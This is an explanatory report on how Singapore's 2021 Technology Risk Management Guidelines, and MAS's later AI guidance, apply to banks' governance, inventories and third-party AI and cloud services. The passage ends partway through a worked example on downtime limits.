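# The Monetary Authority of Singapore's 2021 Technology Risk Management Guidelines and the oversight of AI

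## What the 2021 Guidelines are and how MAS's AI documents refer to them

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its *Technology Risk Management Guidelines* (the 2021 Guidelines) on 18 January 2021 to replace a 2013 edition. They set out how financial institutions in Singapore should govern, buy, build, test, run and protect their technology. They cover topics from data centres to mobile banking apps, but the phrase "artificial intelligence" does not appear in them. Banks nonetheless run AI on the systems that the guidelines cover, and MAS has since written separate documents on AI that leave some topics to its existing technology rules.

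### Whom the guidelines cover and why MAS revised them

The guidelines apply to every financial institution that MAS regulates. The law firm Rajah & Tann lists banks, payment companies, capital markets intermediaries and insurers among them. The guidelines generally do not cover overseas branches and subsidiaries, but the law firm Linklaters noted in *MAS issues updated Technology Risk Management Guidelines* that if an overseas unit provides IT services to the Singapore entity, the institution should keep the unit's practices in line with the guidelines.

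MAS began the revision with a public consultation in 2019. It also drew on talks with the industry and on its cybersecurity advisory panel, according to WongPartnership's *MAS Releases Revised Technology Risk Management Guidelines* (2021). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS revises Technology Risk Management Guidelines to combat heightened cyber risks* (2021) points to three developments since 2013: cloud computing, in which a firm rents computing power from a provider; the spread of application programming interfaces, the channels through which one firm's software exchanges data with another's; and rapid software development, in which teams release small changes often. All three create more places where an attacker or a hurried change can do damage.

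Cyber attacks had also become more worrying. Conventus Law (2021) thought the revision timely because attackers had recently struck widely used network management software. Supply chain attacks like these reach a firm through a product it already trusts. In the preface to the 2021 Guidelines, MAS likewise warns about "weak links in the interconnected financial ecosystem".

The Guidelines have 15 sections. After a preface and a section on how the guidelines apply, Sections 3 and 4 cover governance and the framework for managing technology risk. Sections 5 to 7 cover the stages of a system's life, from project planning and purchase through coding to daily service. Section 8 covers resilience, including backups, disaster recovery and data centres. Sections 9 to 11 cover access control, cryptography, and the security of data and infrastructure. Sections 12 and 13 cover detecting attacks and testing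 defences. Section 14 covers online financial services, and Section 15 covers audit. Three annexes add detail on application security testing, staff use of their own devices for work, and mobile app security.

The three annexes and the sections on cyber security operations and cyber security assessment were new in 2021. PwC's *Overview of the revisions to technology risk management guidelines* lists five more sections that MAS revised heavily. Many of the other expectations came from the 2013 version, as the law firm Baker McKenzie observed, though MAS added guidance for boards and senior management and asked for stricter assessment of outside vendors. Security was plainly the main motive. None of these accounts mentions that a model can work exactly as built and still give a wrong answer, which is the problem MAS later focused on in its AI documents.

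### Legal force

MAS can set binding rules on technology risk in a Notice. Its Guidelines state what supervisors expect, and an institution does not break the law merely by departing from them. Section 2 of the 2021 Guidelines explains the consequences of this difference.

The Guidelines aim to promote sound practices for managing technology risk (paragraph 2.1). How far an institution implements them can depend on the risk and complexity of its services and the technology behind them (paragraph 2.2), so a small payment company and a large bank can meet the same expectation in different ways. MAS says it will consider "the degree of observance with the spirit of the Guidelines" when it supervises an institution. It also says the Guidelines do not set the standard of care that institutions owe their customers, so a customer who loses money when a system fails cannot just quote a paragraph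 to establish the bank's duty.

The word "spirit" matters for AI because it lets supervisors apply the guidelines to a language model even where no defined term includes it. A supervisor can ask whether a bank tested its chatbot as carefully as its other customer-facing software, although no paragraph mentions chatbots. The bank can also appeal to the spirit of the guidelines and reply that a particular control suits ordinary software but achieves nothing for a model, and Section 2 does not resolve that disagreement.

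Outside summaries tend to make the guidelines sound more binding than MAS's wording does. PwC introduces a list of "new and enhanced requirements", and Conventus Law wrote that all regulated institutions are to observe and follow the guidelines. MAS itself nearly always writes "should", and sometimes uses softer wording. For example, an institution "should consider" isolating web browsing from its staff's devices, and "may consider" a bug bounty programme, which rewards outside hackers for finding flaws.

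In paragraph 2.3 MAS describes the guidelines as general guidance that does not replace legislation, and tells institutions to read them together with its notices, directions, codes and other guidelines. The obvious companion is the Notice on technology risk management, which is binding and sets limits in hours. The figures usually given for it are these:

- no more than four hours of unscheduled downtime in a year for each critical system;
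- no more than four hours to recover such a system after a failure;
- one hour to tell MAS about a serious incident after discovering it.

MAS can amend a Notice, so an institution should take the limits from the version in force for its own class of licence.

The 2021 Guidelines contain no such limits. Each institution sets recovery times that match its own business priorities (paragraph 8.2.1), and the paragraphs on incidents include no deadline for reporting to MAS. The main fixed intervals are annual: security training for staff, review of the disaster recovery plan, and penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break in) for systems that anyone can reach from the internet. If an AI model forms part of a critical system, the Notice's limits would apply to its outages but not to errors it makes while running.

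### What the 2021 text contains on AI

MAS comes closest to naming AI in paragraph 12.2.4 of the Guidelines, where it suggests that institutions consider "user behavioural analytics", software that learns from system logs what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. In one of the document's more tentative sentences, MAS says this "might include the use of machine learning algorithms". Machine learning appears here as a way to protect the bank's systems. The paragraph does not address whether the algorithm is reliable, whom it flags by mistake or who is responsible for it.

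A word search understates the overlap, though. Paragraph 14.3.1 calls for real-time monitoring that identifies and blocks fraudulent online transactions, and banks commonly use machine learning for this. When MAS reviewed selected banks for its information paper *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), the AI model risk paper, it found that their fraud detection systems often used models built from decision trees, which reach a prediction through a branching series of tests learnt from data.

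Paragraph 14.2.7 covers biometric login, for example by face or voice. A biometric system can accept an impostor or reject the real customer, and a stricter threshold generally makes the first error less common and the second more common. MAS wants institutions to calibrate the system's performance, as measured by these two error rates, to the risk of the online activity. A bank might therefore tolerate more false rejections before a large transfer than before a balance enquiry. This is the clearest case in the 2021 Guidelines of MAS treating error as a normal property of a working system, to be measured and kept at an acceptable level. MAS applied this approach only to biometrics, though an AI supervisor would also want it for credit scoring and chatbots.

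Elsewhere, the Guidelines use the language of IT security, referring to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. Paragraph 7.7.1 defines an IT incident as an unexpected disruption to an IT service, or a security breach, that compromises one of those properties. On a plain reading of this definition, a bank has not had an incident if its credit model starts to misjudge applicants because the economy has changed, as long as the model runs without interruption or a security breach.

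### The sequence of AI documents

MAS was already working on AI separately when it finished the 2021 Guidelines, which may partly explain why they leave AI out. In 2018 it worked with the industry to draw up principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (14 in all, by Linklaters' count) to promote responsible use of AI and data analytics. In November 2019 it began working with an industry consortium on the Veritas Initiative, which has since produced assessment methods and a toolkit for applying the principles.

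The later documents differ in status as well as date. Digital Policy Alert, a regulatory database, records the steps from November 2025 onwards.

| Date | Document or step | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency principles | Principles written with the industry |
| 18 January 2021 | 2021 Guidelines | Guidelines, in effect from that day |
| December 2024 | AI model risk paper | Information paper on good practices at selected banks |
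| 13 November 2025 | 2025 draft AI guidelines | Consultation draft; comments closed on 31 January 2026 |
| 20 March 2026 | AI risk management toolkit | Handbook and case studies from an industry consortium |
| 7 October 2026 | 2026 AI guidelines | Final guidelines |
| 7 October 2027 | Sections 3 and 4 of the final text | First phase applies |
| 7 October 2028 | Sections 5 and 6 of the final text | Second phase applies |

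The AI model risk paper is based on a review of banks that MAS carried out in mid-2024. It describes the good practices MAS saw and recommends them to other institutions as a reference. At the time, the banks were using generative AI, which produces text or images, mainly to help their own staff rather than to serve customers directly.

The 2025 draft AI guidelines turned this material into proposed expectations. MAS's announcement, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), lists four areas: oversight; risk management systems, policies and procedures; controls over the AI life cycle; and the capabilities and capacity an institution needs. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, MAS proposed a single 12-month transition period.

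The final text keeps the 12-month period for only two of the four sections. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert, the first date covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers life cycle controls and capabilities. Institutions therefore have two years to prepare for the sections on how they develop and run AI.

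As of December 2026, neither phase has begun. A supervisor examining a bank's AI can hold the bank to the 2021 Guidelines, which have been in effect for almost six years, and can point to the 2024 good practices. The life cycle controls written for AI will not take effect for nearly two years. Tan reported that MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence.

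### How the AI documents point back to the technology guidelines

The clearest link to the 2021 Guidelines is in paragraph 3.5 of the AI model risk paper. MAS observes there that the risks of AI go beyond model risk management (the checks a bank applies to quantitative models because their outputs may be wrong or misused) and extend to data governance, technology and cyber risk, and third-party risk. For these areas, which the paper does not cover, MAS writes that existing requirements and expectations "would apply, where relevant", including its guidelines on technology and outsourcing risk management. Footnote 19 refers readers to Annex B for links to the publications. Paragraph 3.5 does not give the title of the 2021 Guidelines, but the description fits them because they are MAS's guidelines on technology risk management.

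MAS uses the qualification "where relevant" but does not say which paragraphs of the 2021 Guidelines suit a credit model, which suit a chatbot and which suit neither. Each bank has to work that out for itself, and two banks could reasonably reach different answers.

Paragraph 4.1 of the same paper supports this reading. MAS considers existing risk governance frameworks still relevant to AI, and footnote 20 lists the usual ones besides model risk management: data, technology and cyber, third-party risk, and legal and compliance. But a number of banks had also set up forums to bring these functions together, partly to address gaps between them. Most had reviewed their existing policies and updated them where necessary. Some updates went beyond ordinary IT policy, such as new procedures for models that continually update on new data. The banks thus treated technology risk management as one component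 among several and did not expect it to cover AI without changes.

To define AI, most banks extended the definitions in their existing model risk policies to cover features specific to AI (paragraph 5.1.2). The staff who control model risk often made the final decision on whether a system used AI. Some banks explained that they took this approach because uncertain outputs are a source of risk in both AI and conventional models. MAS similarly writes in paragraph 3.1 that a key difference between AI-based systems and others is the use of AI models, which can add uncertainty to outcomes. The 2021 Guidelines contain little on that uncertainty outside the paragraph on biometrics.

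However, this evidence comes from selected banks, which have long experience with quantitative models. MAS noted that the maturity of AI model risk management may vary widely between institutions. A small payment company may well have no model risk team to borrow definitions from. The 2021 Guidelines do apply to it, and they could be its more natural starting point, even though they fit the problem less well.

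Lawyers link the 2025 draft to MAS's earlier work on AI. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a note on the consultation, describes the draft as complementing the 2018 principles, and Rahmat Lim & Partners trace it to the 2024 review of banks and to discussions with institutions. These origins alone do not establish a link to the 2021 Guidelines.

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) summarises MAS's statement on the 2026 AI guidelines as having four main expectations: clear accountability for AI risks, management of those risks across the life cycle, management of third-party AI, and application in proportion to risk. The last closely matches paragraph 2.2 of the 2021 Guidelines. Paragraph 2.3 creates a more formal link, because MAS used it to tell institutions to read the 2021 Guidelines alongside "other guidelines that MAS may issue from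 time to time". An institution should therefore read the 2021 and 2026 guidelines together, whether or not the newer text refers to the older. Paragraph 2.3 gives no rule for cases where the two conflict.

MAS has also dealt with other new threats through separate initiatives. In July 2024 it published an information paper on the cyber risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the manipulation of deployed models. In July 2026 it set up a task force with the Association of Banks in Singapore on the cyber and technology risks of frontier AI. CNA's *MAS flags major AI, quantum computing risks to financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS also planned to issue supervisory expectations on quantum resilience, which is relevant to the cryptography in Section 10, before the end of 2026. An institution that wants to know what MAS expects of one AI system may have to consult several documents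 with different dates, scopes and legal standing.

The 2021 Guidelines do not cover overseas subsidiaries unless they provide IT services to the Singapore entity, whereas the 2026 AI guidelines apply on a group basis, according to Digital Policy Alert. If a Singapore bank's subsidiary abroad uses an AI model for its own local lending, the bank may have to account for that model under the AI guidelines from October 2027, while the servers and software that run it remain outside the 2021 Guidelines.

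## Assigning responsibility and recording where AI is used

To apply any of these documents to an AI system, a bank must first know that the system exists and who is responsible for it. Sections 3, 4 and 6 of the 2021 Guidelines cover both matters for technology in general.

### Directors, managers and the two technology heads

In the 2021 Guidelines, MAS gives seven duties to the board or a committee acting for it (paragraph 3.1.7) and five to senior management (paragraph 3.1.8). Sorted by subject, they are:

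| Subject | Board or its committee | Senior management |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Ensure that a sound one exists | Establish it, along with the strategy |
| Strategy | Review regularly whether it is still relevant | Manage risks according to the framework and strategy |
| Risk appetite | Approve the statement of appetite and tolerance | |
| Policies and procedures | | Ensure that they are sound and that staff apply them |
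| People | Give the responsible executives enough authority, resources and access to the board; assess management's competence | Set out clearly what each member of staff is responsible for |
| Independent checks | Ensure that there is a technology risk function with its own view; ensure that there is an independent audit function | |
| Reporting | | Tell the board promptly about serious developments and incidents |

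Broadly, managers build and run the arrangements, and directors make sure these exist and work. Directors also hear from the risk function and the auditors, who do not run the technology. This helps with AI because a team that has worked on a model for a year may be slow to report that it performs badly.

The board and senior management should also ensure that the institution appoints a head of IT and a head of information security, with at least the chief executive's approval (paragraph 3.1.3). In a footnote, MAS makes the head of IT principally responsible for IT strategy, daily operations and IT risks, and the head of information security responsible for protecting information assets. Neither description clearly covers a lending model that runs securely but rejects applicants it should accept, so both heads could do their jobs without anyone being responsible for that problem. A bank could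 treat it as an IT risk, or assign it to the lending business or the model risk team.

MAS expects the board and senior management each to include members who understand technology risk (paragraph 3.1.2), and directors to receive training on it (paragraph 3.6.3). Staff should be trained annually, but MAS sets no interval for directors. At a minimum, the training programme should cover current security threats, the institution's security policies and each person's duty to protect its assets. A director could complete it and not think to ask how often a model is wrong. By 2024, the banks that MAS reviewed for the AI model risk paper planned to train senior executives as well as staff in AI.

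### How risk appetite is meant to limit a decision

The board approves a statement of risk appetite, which is the kind and amount of risk it has agreed to accept, and key IT decisions should follow that statement (paragraph 3.1.5). The institution rates the likelihood and impact of each risk, applies controls, and assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It should define the criteria for accepting the remaining risk and who has the authority to accept it (paragraph 4.4.2).

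Suppose a bank wants to launch a customer chatbot by the end of the year, and its board has agreed to accept almost no risk of showing one customer's details to another. Testers find that the chatbot occasionally does this. The developers add a filter, which makes the error rarer but does not eliminate it. Someone the bank has authorised to accept risks of that size, rather than the project manager, must then compare the test results with the board's statement and decide whether the error is rare enough. If the risk is still too high, the bank can delay the launch, restrict the chatbot to general questions, or ask the board to change its risk appetite openly.

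For AI, a board needs to specify in its risk appetite statement which errors it will tolerate, how often, and who may bear the consequences. A statement of "low appetite for technology risk" would not have stopped anything in this example, and neither would a limit on hours of downtime, since the chatbot was available throughout. The 2021 Guidelines do not prevent a board from setting such limits on errors, but their emphasis on security and resilience makes these limits easy to leave out.

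### The asset inventory and the risk register

An institution should identify the information assets that support its business, classify them by security or criticality, assign them owners, and set policies for managing them (paragraph 3.3.1). It should keep an inventory of all these assets, review it periodically and update it whenever something changes (paragraph 3.3.2). MAS defines information assets as data, hardware and software, including those that the institution rents or that its service providers use to serve it. An AI model is software, and the records used to train it are data, so both belong in the inventory.

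An inventory of assets does not necessarily show what the institution does with them. A bank might license one language model and use it to summarise market research and to draft replies to complaints. The inventory could list the model as one software entry with one owner, even though a mistake in a reply to a customer matters far more than one in a research summary.

The risk register is closer to what AI oversight needs because it lists risks. Each technology risk should have a risk owner, who is accountable for ensuring that the institution puts the right measures in place (paragraph 4.1.3). The institution uses the register to monitor and report these risks, and should report significant ones to the board and senior management (paragraph 4.5.2). A useful entry for a credit model might be "approves too many weak applicants after a rise in unemployment", with the head of consumer lending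 as its owner.

MAS describes risk identification as a search for threats and vulnerabilities, and its examples are internal sabotage, malware and data theft. Someone working through that list would be unlikely to think of a rise in unemployment. MAS also allows a function, or even a group of functions, to be the risk owner. This is realistic for AI, where the data, the model and the lending decision often belong to different departments, but a supervisor may then have three departments to question and no single person who had to act. In a footnote, MAS suggests a matrix that records who is responsible, who is accountable, and whom to consult or inform, which would partly address this problem.

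### Public chatbots and other software that staff adopt

Neither record helps much with software that nobody has reported. In paragraph 6.5.1, MAS uses the term "shadow IT" for hardware, software and services that the IT department does not manage. It describes business staff using or building simple tools to analyse data and produce reports. An institution should treat shadow IT as part of its information assets and monitor its use. It should also assess the risk of applications that staff build or acquire, approve them before use, and ensure that they are properly tested.

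If a relationship manager pastes a client's complaint into a public chatbot and asks for a summary, the client's details go to an outside company that may have no agreement with the bank. Under Section 6.5 of the guidelines, the bank would look for such use on its network, decide which tools to approve and for what kinds of data, and block or restrict the rest. It would probably also need to offer an approved tool that does the same job, since staff could otherwise retype the complaint into a chatbot on their own phones. The same process applies when an analyst asks a chatbot to write a small program that calculates fees, because the program is an application and needs approval and testing like any other.

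MAS mentions two dangers here, leaks of sensitive data and malware. An approved chatbot on a secure network can avoid both and still invent a contract clause that a member of staff then relies on. The requirement for "proper testing" could cover this, but testing whether an application works reveals little about how carefully people read its answers. A bank would have to add its own rules on which answers staff must check against the original document.

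### AI forums and AI inventories

Some banks had partly filled these gaps with cross-functional AI forums, which MAS noted in the AI model risk paper. Members typically came from data and analytics, risk, legal and compliance, technology, audit and the business departments. The forums often set a common framework for AI risk, examined proposals that needed several kinds of expertise, and checked whether the bank's rules were keeping pace with its use of AI. Some banks also mapped their principles for responsible AI to specific controls, and each control to a responsible function. This assigned responsibility for principles such as fairness, which the 2021 duties alone do not do.

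MAS presents the forums as good practice but does not compare banks that had them with banks that did not. The argument for them is that AI problems cross departmental boundaries, which is reasonable. But a forum can make it unclear who is accountable if each department assumes that another has looked at the difficult part.

Most of the banks also kept a formal AI inventory. A main aim was to keep each system within the purpose, country and other conditions for which it was approved. MAS warns that approval in one jurisdiction should not automatically count in another, because the data and assumptions may differ and the system may perform worse. For example, a model that predicts defaults well in Singapore may have been trained on data that included no borrowers like those in Jakarta.

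A typical entry in an AI inventory covered the system's output, what it depended on, any exceptions to bank policy, its use of personal data, and the people who owned, built, checked and used it. One bank linked its inventory to its records of data, technology and operational controls, so that staff could trace each use of AI to the systems it relied on. This seems the most natural way to connect an AI inventory with the asset inventory in the 2021 Guidelines. A small number of banks still relied on spreadsheets, which MAS considered more likely to go out of date.

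### Rating two uses

The inventory usually records a risk materiality rating, which determines how much checking and monitoring each use of AI needs. Most banks based the rating on impact (how much errors could harm the bank, its customers or others), complexity (how complex the technology is or how new the use is) and reliance (how much the AI does without human involvement). MAS gives no formula for combining the three. The ratings below are one plausible outcome for two hypothetical uses.

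| | Internal research summariser | Credit-decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Low: an analyst loses time or misses a point | High: the bank makes bad loans or wrongly refuses customers |
| Complexity | High: a large language model that can invent details | Medium: decision trees using income and repayment records |
| Reliance | Low: the analyst has the original report | High: the model decides most applications unaided |
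| Overall rating | Lower | Higher |
| Controls | Baseline standards, an inventory entry and review by a fellow developer before launch | The baseline plus stricter performance standards, independent validation before launch and closer monitoring |

Most banks applied baseline standards to all AI and added enhanced standards for higher-risk uses, so the summariser must still meet the baseline. Its rating applies only to its current use. If credit officers start using it to summarise loan applications, its impact rises, and so does the bank's reliance on it, because the officers may never read the full documents. The inventory should show that nobody has approved this use, and the bank should rate it separately.

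The more complex system in the table gets the lower rating, but how much complexity should count is disputed. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial and law firms in Asia, used much the same contrast in its response to the 2025 draft AI guidelines. Most of its members thought that impact and reliance should determine the rating and that complexity should only adjust it. ASIFMA also objected to treating every AI agent as complex, which would make the label less useful as agents become more common.

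This is persuasive for the overall rating, since a customer who loses a home loan is no better off if the model was simple. But complexity also affects how easily a bank can find errors. A credit officer can follow a short decision tree and notice that it penalises the wrong thing, but cannot do this with a large neural network. Complexity therefore seems more useful for deciding how to check a use of AI than for rating how much that use matters.

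### Board duties and proportionality in the 2025 draft and the 2026 text

In the 2025 draft, MAS proposed specific AI responsibilities for boards and senior management. It also proposed a dedicated cross-functional committee for any institution whose overall AI risk was material, which would have made some banks' practice a general expectation. ASIFMA considered the board duties too detailed. It wanted directors to set the tone, strategy and risk appetite, and leave execution and daily oversight to committees and managers.

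The 2021 Guidelines already allow much of that division, because a committee can carry out all seven of the board's duties. They still expect more of directors than ASIFMA's short list does, including judging whether managers are competent and checking that independent auditors are in place. It would be odd to expect less of a board for AI than for other technology.

ASIFMA argued that most institutions already have risk or cybersecurity committees that could do the proposed committee's work. It also asked MAS to accept global or regional committees, and a senior risk officer based outside Singapore. This would avoid duplication, since international banks often build their AI centrally. However, the people with authority over a model used on Singapore customers may know little about those customers, and ASIFMA accepted that institutions should show "appropriate local adaptation".

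ASIFMA's wider concern was that the draft could require full AI governance for minor internal tools, which it considered disproportionate. It found the treatment of simple tools unclear because the annex suggested that AI outside business processes, such as a tool for summarising research papers, needed only basic policies, while a footnote implied that life cycle controls might still apply. It also could not tell whether such tools had to go in the inventory, or whether several agents on one system needed separate entries. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* describes the proposals as generally less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but likely to require major compliance exercises.

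ASIFMA proposed that the AI inventory include full details for higher-risk uses and a minimal entry for the rest. This fits the 2021 Guidelines, which call for a list of all information assets but let an institution manage each according to its criticality. Leaving low-risk uses out entirely would be harder to defend, because a bank has to record and assess a use before it can know that the risk is low.

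MAS's reported replies were general. According to Tan, MAS said that respondents had expressed "strong support" for a principles-based approach in proportion to risk, and that institutions should work out how to meet the expectations given the nature and scale of their AI use. It also adopted a phased timetable, which ASIFMA had asked it to consider. In the 2026 AI guidelines, MAS expects boards and senior management to set a clear risk appetite, frameworks, policies and procedures as part of their oversight. These duties are close to those of 2021, applied to AI. Tan's report does not include a reply on the dedicated committee or on complexity, so it leaves the outcome of those arguments unclear.

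### What happened to DBS Bank

In the best-known recent example of MAS acting on technology failures, outages over a 40-hour period in November 2021 left many customers of DBS, Singapore's largest bank, without digital banking. In February 2022, MAS required DBS to multiply its risk-weighted assets for operational risk by 1.5. Risk-weighted assets measure a bank's exposure and determine how much capital it must hold, so DBS had to hold an extra S$930 million. The bank keeps this money, unlike a fine, but has less room to expand or pay dividends. Euromoney's *DBS receives public rebuke and capital hit over digital outages* called the action an "embarrassing, if financially mild, rebuke".

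DBS had another widespread failure of its digital services on 29 March 2023. In April, MAS ordered an independent review of the people, processes and technology behind these services, as Investment International's *Singapore regulator puts six month pause on DBS Bank's non-essential activities* reports. After another disruption in May, MAS raised the multiplier to 1.8. This brought the total extra capital to about S$1.6 billion, including the 2022 requirement, according to Fintech News Singapore's *DBS faces 6 months freeze on IT changes*.

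DBS had another outage on 14 October. Business Today's *S'pore Regulator Bars DBS For 6 Months From New Business Acquisitions* (2023) compared it with MAS's annual limit of four hours of unscheduled downtime. On 1 November, MAS barred DBS for six months from making non-essential IT changes, acquiring new businesses, or reducing its branch and cash machine networks in Singapore. DBS expected its planned structural changes to take up to 24 months.

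Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS also expected DBS to hold its senior management accountable for the lapses. In February 2024, the Singapore press reported that DBS had cut the 2023 bonuses of its chief executive and other senior managers. This roughly follows the division of responsibility in the 2021 Guidelines, since MAS put pressure on the bank, which then held its own managers accountable.

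MAS let the pause end on 30 April 2024 but kept the 1.8 multiplier (Ang, 2024, *DBS may resume non-essential banking activities but higher capital buffer stays*). DBS (2024) promised that resuming normal activity would not dilute its focus on resilience. Two days later its services failed again. MAS told The Straits Times that DBS had made substantive progress but had not finished its repairs, according to Singapore Law Watch's *MAS to ensure DBS identifies root cause of recent disruptions*. The penalties clearly got the attention of DBS's leaders, but the record does not show how much the penalties improved reliability.

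None of these accounts cites an AI system as a cause of the outages. Customers notice an outage at once, and a supervisor can measure it in hours. A faulty credit model may not cause an outage, and the people it wrongly refuses may never find out why. MAS would need the bank's own record of what the model was approved to do, who approved it and who was responsible for monitoring it before it could hold anyone accountable for those refusals.

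## Buying AI and cloud services from third parties

A bank that buys a model can record who approved it and for what purpose, but the vendor holds much of the information about how it works. Most of the banks in MAS's 2024 review were using generative AI that an outside company had trained, according to the AI model risk paper. These models often run on rented computers, so the bank also depends on a cloud provider.

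### Services outside the outsourcing rules

MAS has separate rules for outsourcing, but many technology purchases do not meet its definition of outsourcing. In paragraph 3.4.1 of the 2021 Guidelines, MAS acknowledges this and applies its technology risk expectations to those purchases too, because a system failure or security breach at the third party can harm the institution and its customers whether or not the service counts as outsourcing.

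A bank that subscribes to an online tool for summarising research reports may reasonably decide that this is not outsourcing. But if analysts upload client portfolios to the tool, a breach at the vendor exposes those clients just as a breach at an outsourced data centre would. Linklaters noted that MAS stressed in 2021 that using a third party should not weaken an institution's controls.

### Checks before signing

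Before it signs a contract, the institution should assess risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the systems and data at the third party (paragraph 3.4.2). When it buys a system, it should also check that the vendor is qualified and examine how the vendor develops software and controls quality, and it should do this more thoroughly for more critical projects (paragraphs 5.3.1 and 5.3.2). If an off-the-shelf product does not meet the institution's security requirements, the institution should add its own controls before using it.

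An ordinary software vendor can answer most of these questions by describing its code reviews and sharing its test reports. A language model vendor can do the same for the software around the model, but the model's behaviour depends heavily on its training data. MAS found that vendors may be reluctant to disclose proprietary information about that data or their algorithms. A bank could therefore complete every check in Section 5.3 and still not know whether the training data contained anything about customers like its own.

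Paragraph 3.4.2 ties the assessment to a new agreement, but a vendor may add an AI assistant to office software that the bank bought years ago. A bank that assesses vendors only at signing would miss the addition.

In paragraph 5.3.4, MAS advises institutions to consider a source code escrow agreement in case a vendor can no longer support its product. Under such an agreement, an independent party holds a copy of the code and releases it if the vendor fails. This works if the bank can run and maintain the code itself. But a hosted language model also needs its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to produce answers, and the source code does not include them. The vendor could put the weights in escrow too, but it might well refuse because they are its most valuable asset, and the bank would still need the hardware and engineers to run the model.

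Where escrow is not possible, MAS expects the institution to identify alternative software, which is more realistic for AI than escrow. A bank could choose a second vendor or run an open-source model on its own servers. Some banks in the 2024 review already ran such models, although they did so to keep sensitive data under their control. Two models can respond differently to the same instructions, so the bank has to test the alternative before it needs it.

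### Connections and access to data

Banks usually reach a hosted model through an application programming interface. Section 6.4 of the guidelines covers these interfaces at length, but it mainly addresses outside firms connecting to the bank, such as a budgeting app that reads customers' balances. The bank should vet each firm's business, cyber security, reputation and track record. It should also log who connected, when, and what data they accessed, and be able to cut off access promptly after a breach.

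When the bank uses a hosted language model, it sends customer information out in its requests. The vetting criteria and MAS's call for strong encryption still make sense, but a log of who entered the bank's systems would not show what left them, so the bank would also need to log its own requests. It could filter those requests to replace personal details with placeholders, as the AI model risk paper describes. Section 6.4 fits better when a vendor's AI agent retrieves records from the bank's systems, because the agent is then an outside party connecting to the bank.

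Providers with access to the bank's information assets should face the same monitoring and access restrictions as its own staff (paragraph 9.1.8). The systems they manage should meet the same security standards as the bank's (paragraph 11.1.2). If a model vendor stores requests and lets its engineers read them to investigate misuse, those engineers can see bank data. The bank would need the vendor to restrict and log the engineers' access, or to agree not to store the requests.

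To reduce this exposure, some of the banks that MAS reviewed used cloud resources that they did not share with other organisations. Banks also relied on legal agreements, tools that detect data leaks, and limits on how sensitive the data in a request could be.

### The rules on cloud and outsourcing

Although cloud computing was one reason for the 2021 revision, MAS barely mentions it by name in the Guidelines. Section 11 gives cloud as an example of a storage platform and lists cloud storage among the internet services that staff might use without permission. Section 11.4, on virtualisation, is more relevant to how a cloud works. Virtualisation lets several virtual machines share one physical computer, and the section warns that a failure or breach in one virtual machine can affect the others. However, these paragraphs do not explain how a bank and a cloud provider should divide security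 work.

MAS issued its *Advisory on Addressing the Technology and Cyber Security Risks Associated with Public Cloud Adoption* on 1 June 2021. A public cloud is one that many customers share. In a report on the advisory, Deloitte lists resilience, outsourcing, concentration, staff skills and vendor lock-in (the difficulty of leaving a provider) among the risks to manage. MAS also advises that contracts clearly set out each party's cybersecurity responsibilities, according to Baker McKenzie's *Contract requirements*. Typically, the provider secures the buildings and machines while the bank controls who can log in. The provider's physical security does not protect customer records if the bank accidentally makes the folder containing them public.

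A bank's AI chatbot vendor may use another company's language model, which runs on a third company's cloud. The bank may have a contract only with the vendor, so that contract has to cover what the other two companies do with the bank's data.

The advisory applies to public cloud use generally. If the arrangement is also outsourcing, further rules apply. For banks, these include outsourcing guidelines and MAS Notice 658, which took effect on 11 December 2024 and sets binding requirements for managing outsourced services. Separate outsourcing guidelines apply to other institutions.

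The strictest terms apply to material outsourcing. Baker McKenzie's *Regulated cloud outsourcing* defines this as an arrangement whose failure or breach could materially affect the institution's business, reputation, profitability or ability to manage risk and comply with the law. An arrangement involving customer information also qualifies if a leak could materially affect customers. An AI service that reads loan applications could therefore qualify even if it makes no lending decisions.

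Baker McKenzie's list of contract terms includes the bank's right to end the contract if the provider becomes insolvent, changes ownership, suffers a security breach or becomes demonstrably less able to perform. It also includes a smooth transition when the contract ends and a requirement that the provider get the bank's consent before subcontracting any part of a material arrangement.

These terms suit AI reasonably well but need some additions. A bank can show that a payment processor has deteriorated by counting failed transactions, but for a model it needs an agreed measure of accuracy and test results from the start of the contract. The contract should also state whether a chatbot vendor needs the bank's consent to replace the language model inside its product.

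Banks can find more practical advice in the cloud guide of the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS). ABS (2024) updated the guide for the first time since 2019, partly to reflect the 2021 Guidelines and the cloud advisory. Its voluntary recommendations address risks such as data from different customers mixing on shared systems and a provider processing data in several countries.

### Availability and the fallback

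If a provider manages an institution's information assets, the institution should assess the provider's disaster recovery capability and ensure that the recovery arrangements meet its business needs. It should also work with the provider to test the recovery steps that they must carry out together (paragraph 8.3.4). A global model provider is unlikely to schedule a joint exercise with every small customer, but a bank can still test its own part by cutting the connection to the model and checking whether its service keeps running.

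A provider that promises 99.9% availability can be down for 8.76 hours a year (0.1% of 8,760 hours) without breaking its promise. That is more than twice the four-hour limit for critical systems in the Notice on technology risk management.

| Promised availability | Downtime allowed in a year | Within four hours? |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 43.8 hours | No |
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | No |
| 99.95% | 4.38 hours | No |
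| 99.99% | 53 minutes | Yes |

A provider could therefore keep its promise while the bank breaches the Notice, and compensation from the provider would not undo the breach. The bank should also check how the contract counts downtime, because a provider may exclude planned maintenance.

The model's downtime counts in full only if the critical system stops whenever the model does. Suppose a bank holds every online payment until a vendor's fraud model has scored it. The bank's own equipment causes one hour of downtime a year, which leaves three hours for everything else. The vendor's model is down for the full 8.76 hours it is allowed, in 12 outages of about 44 minutes each.

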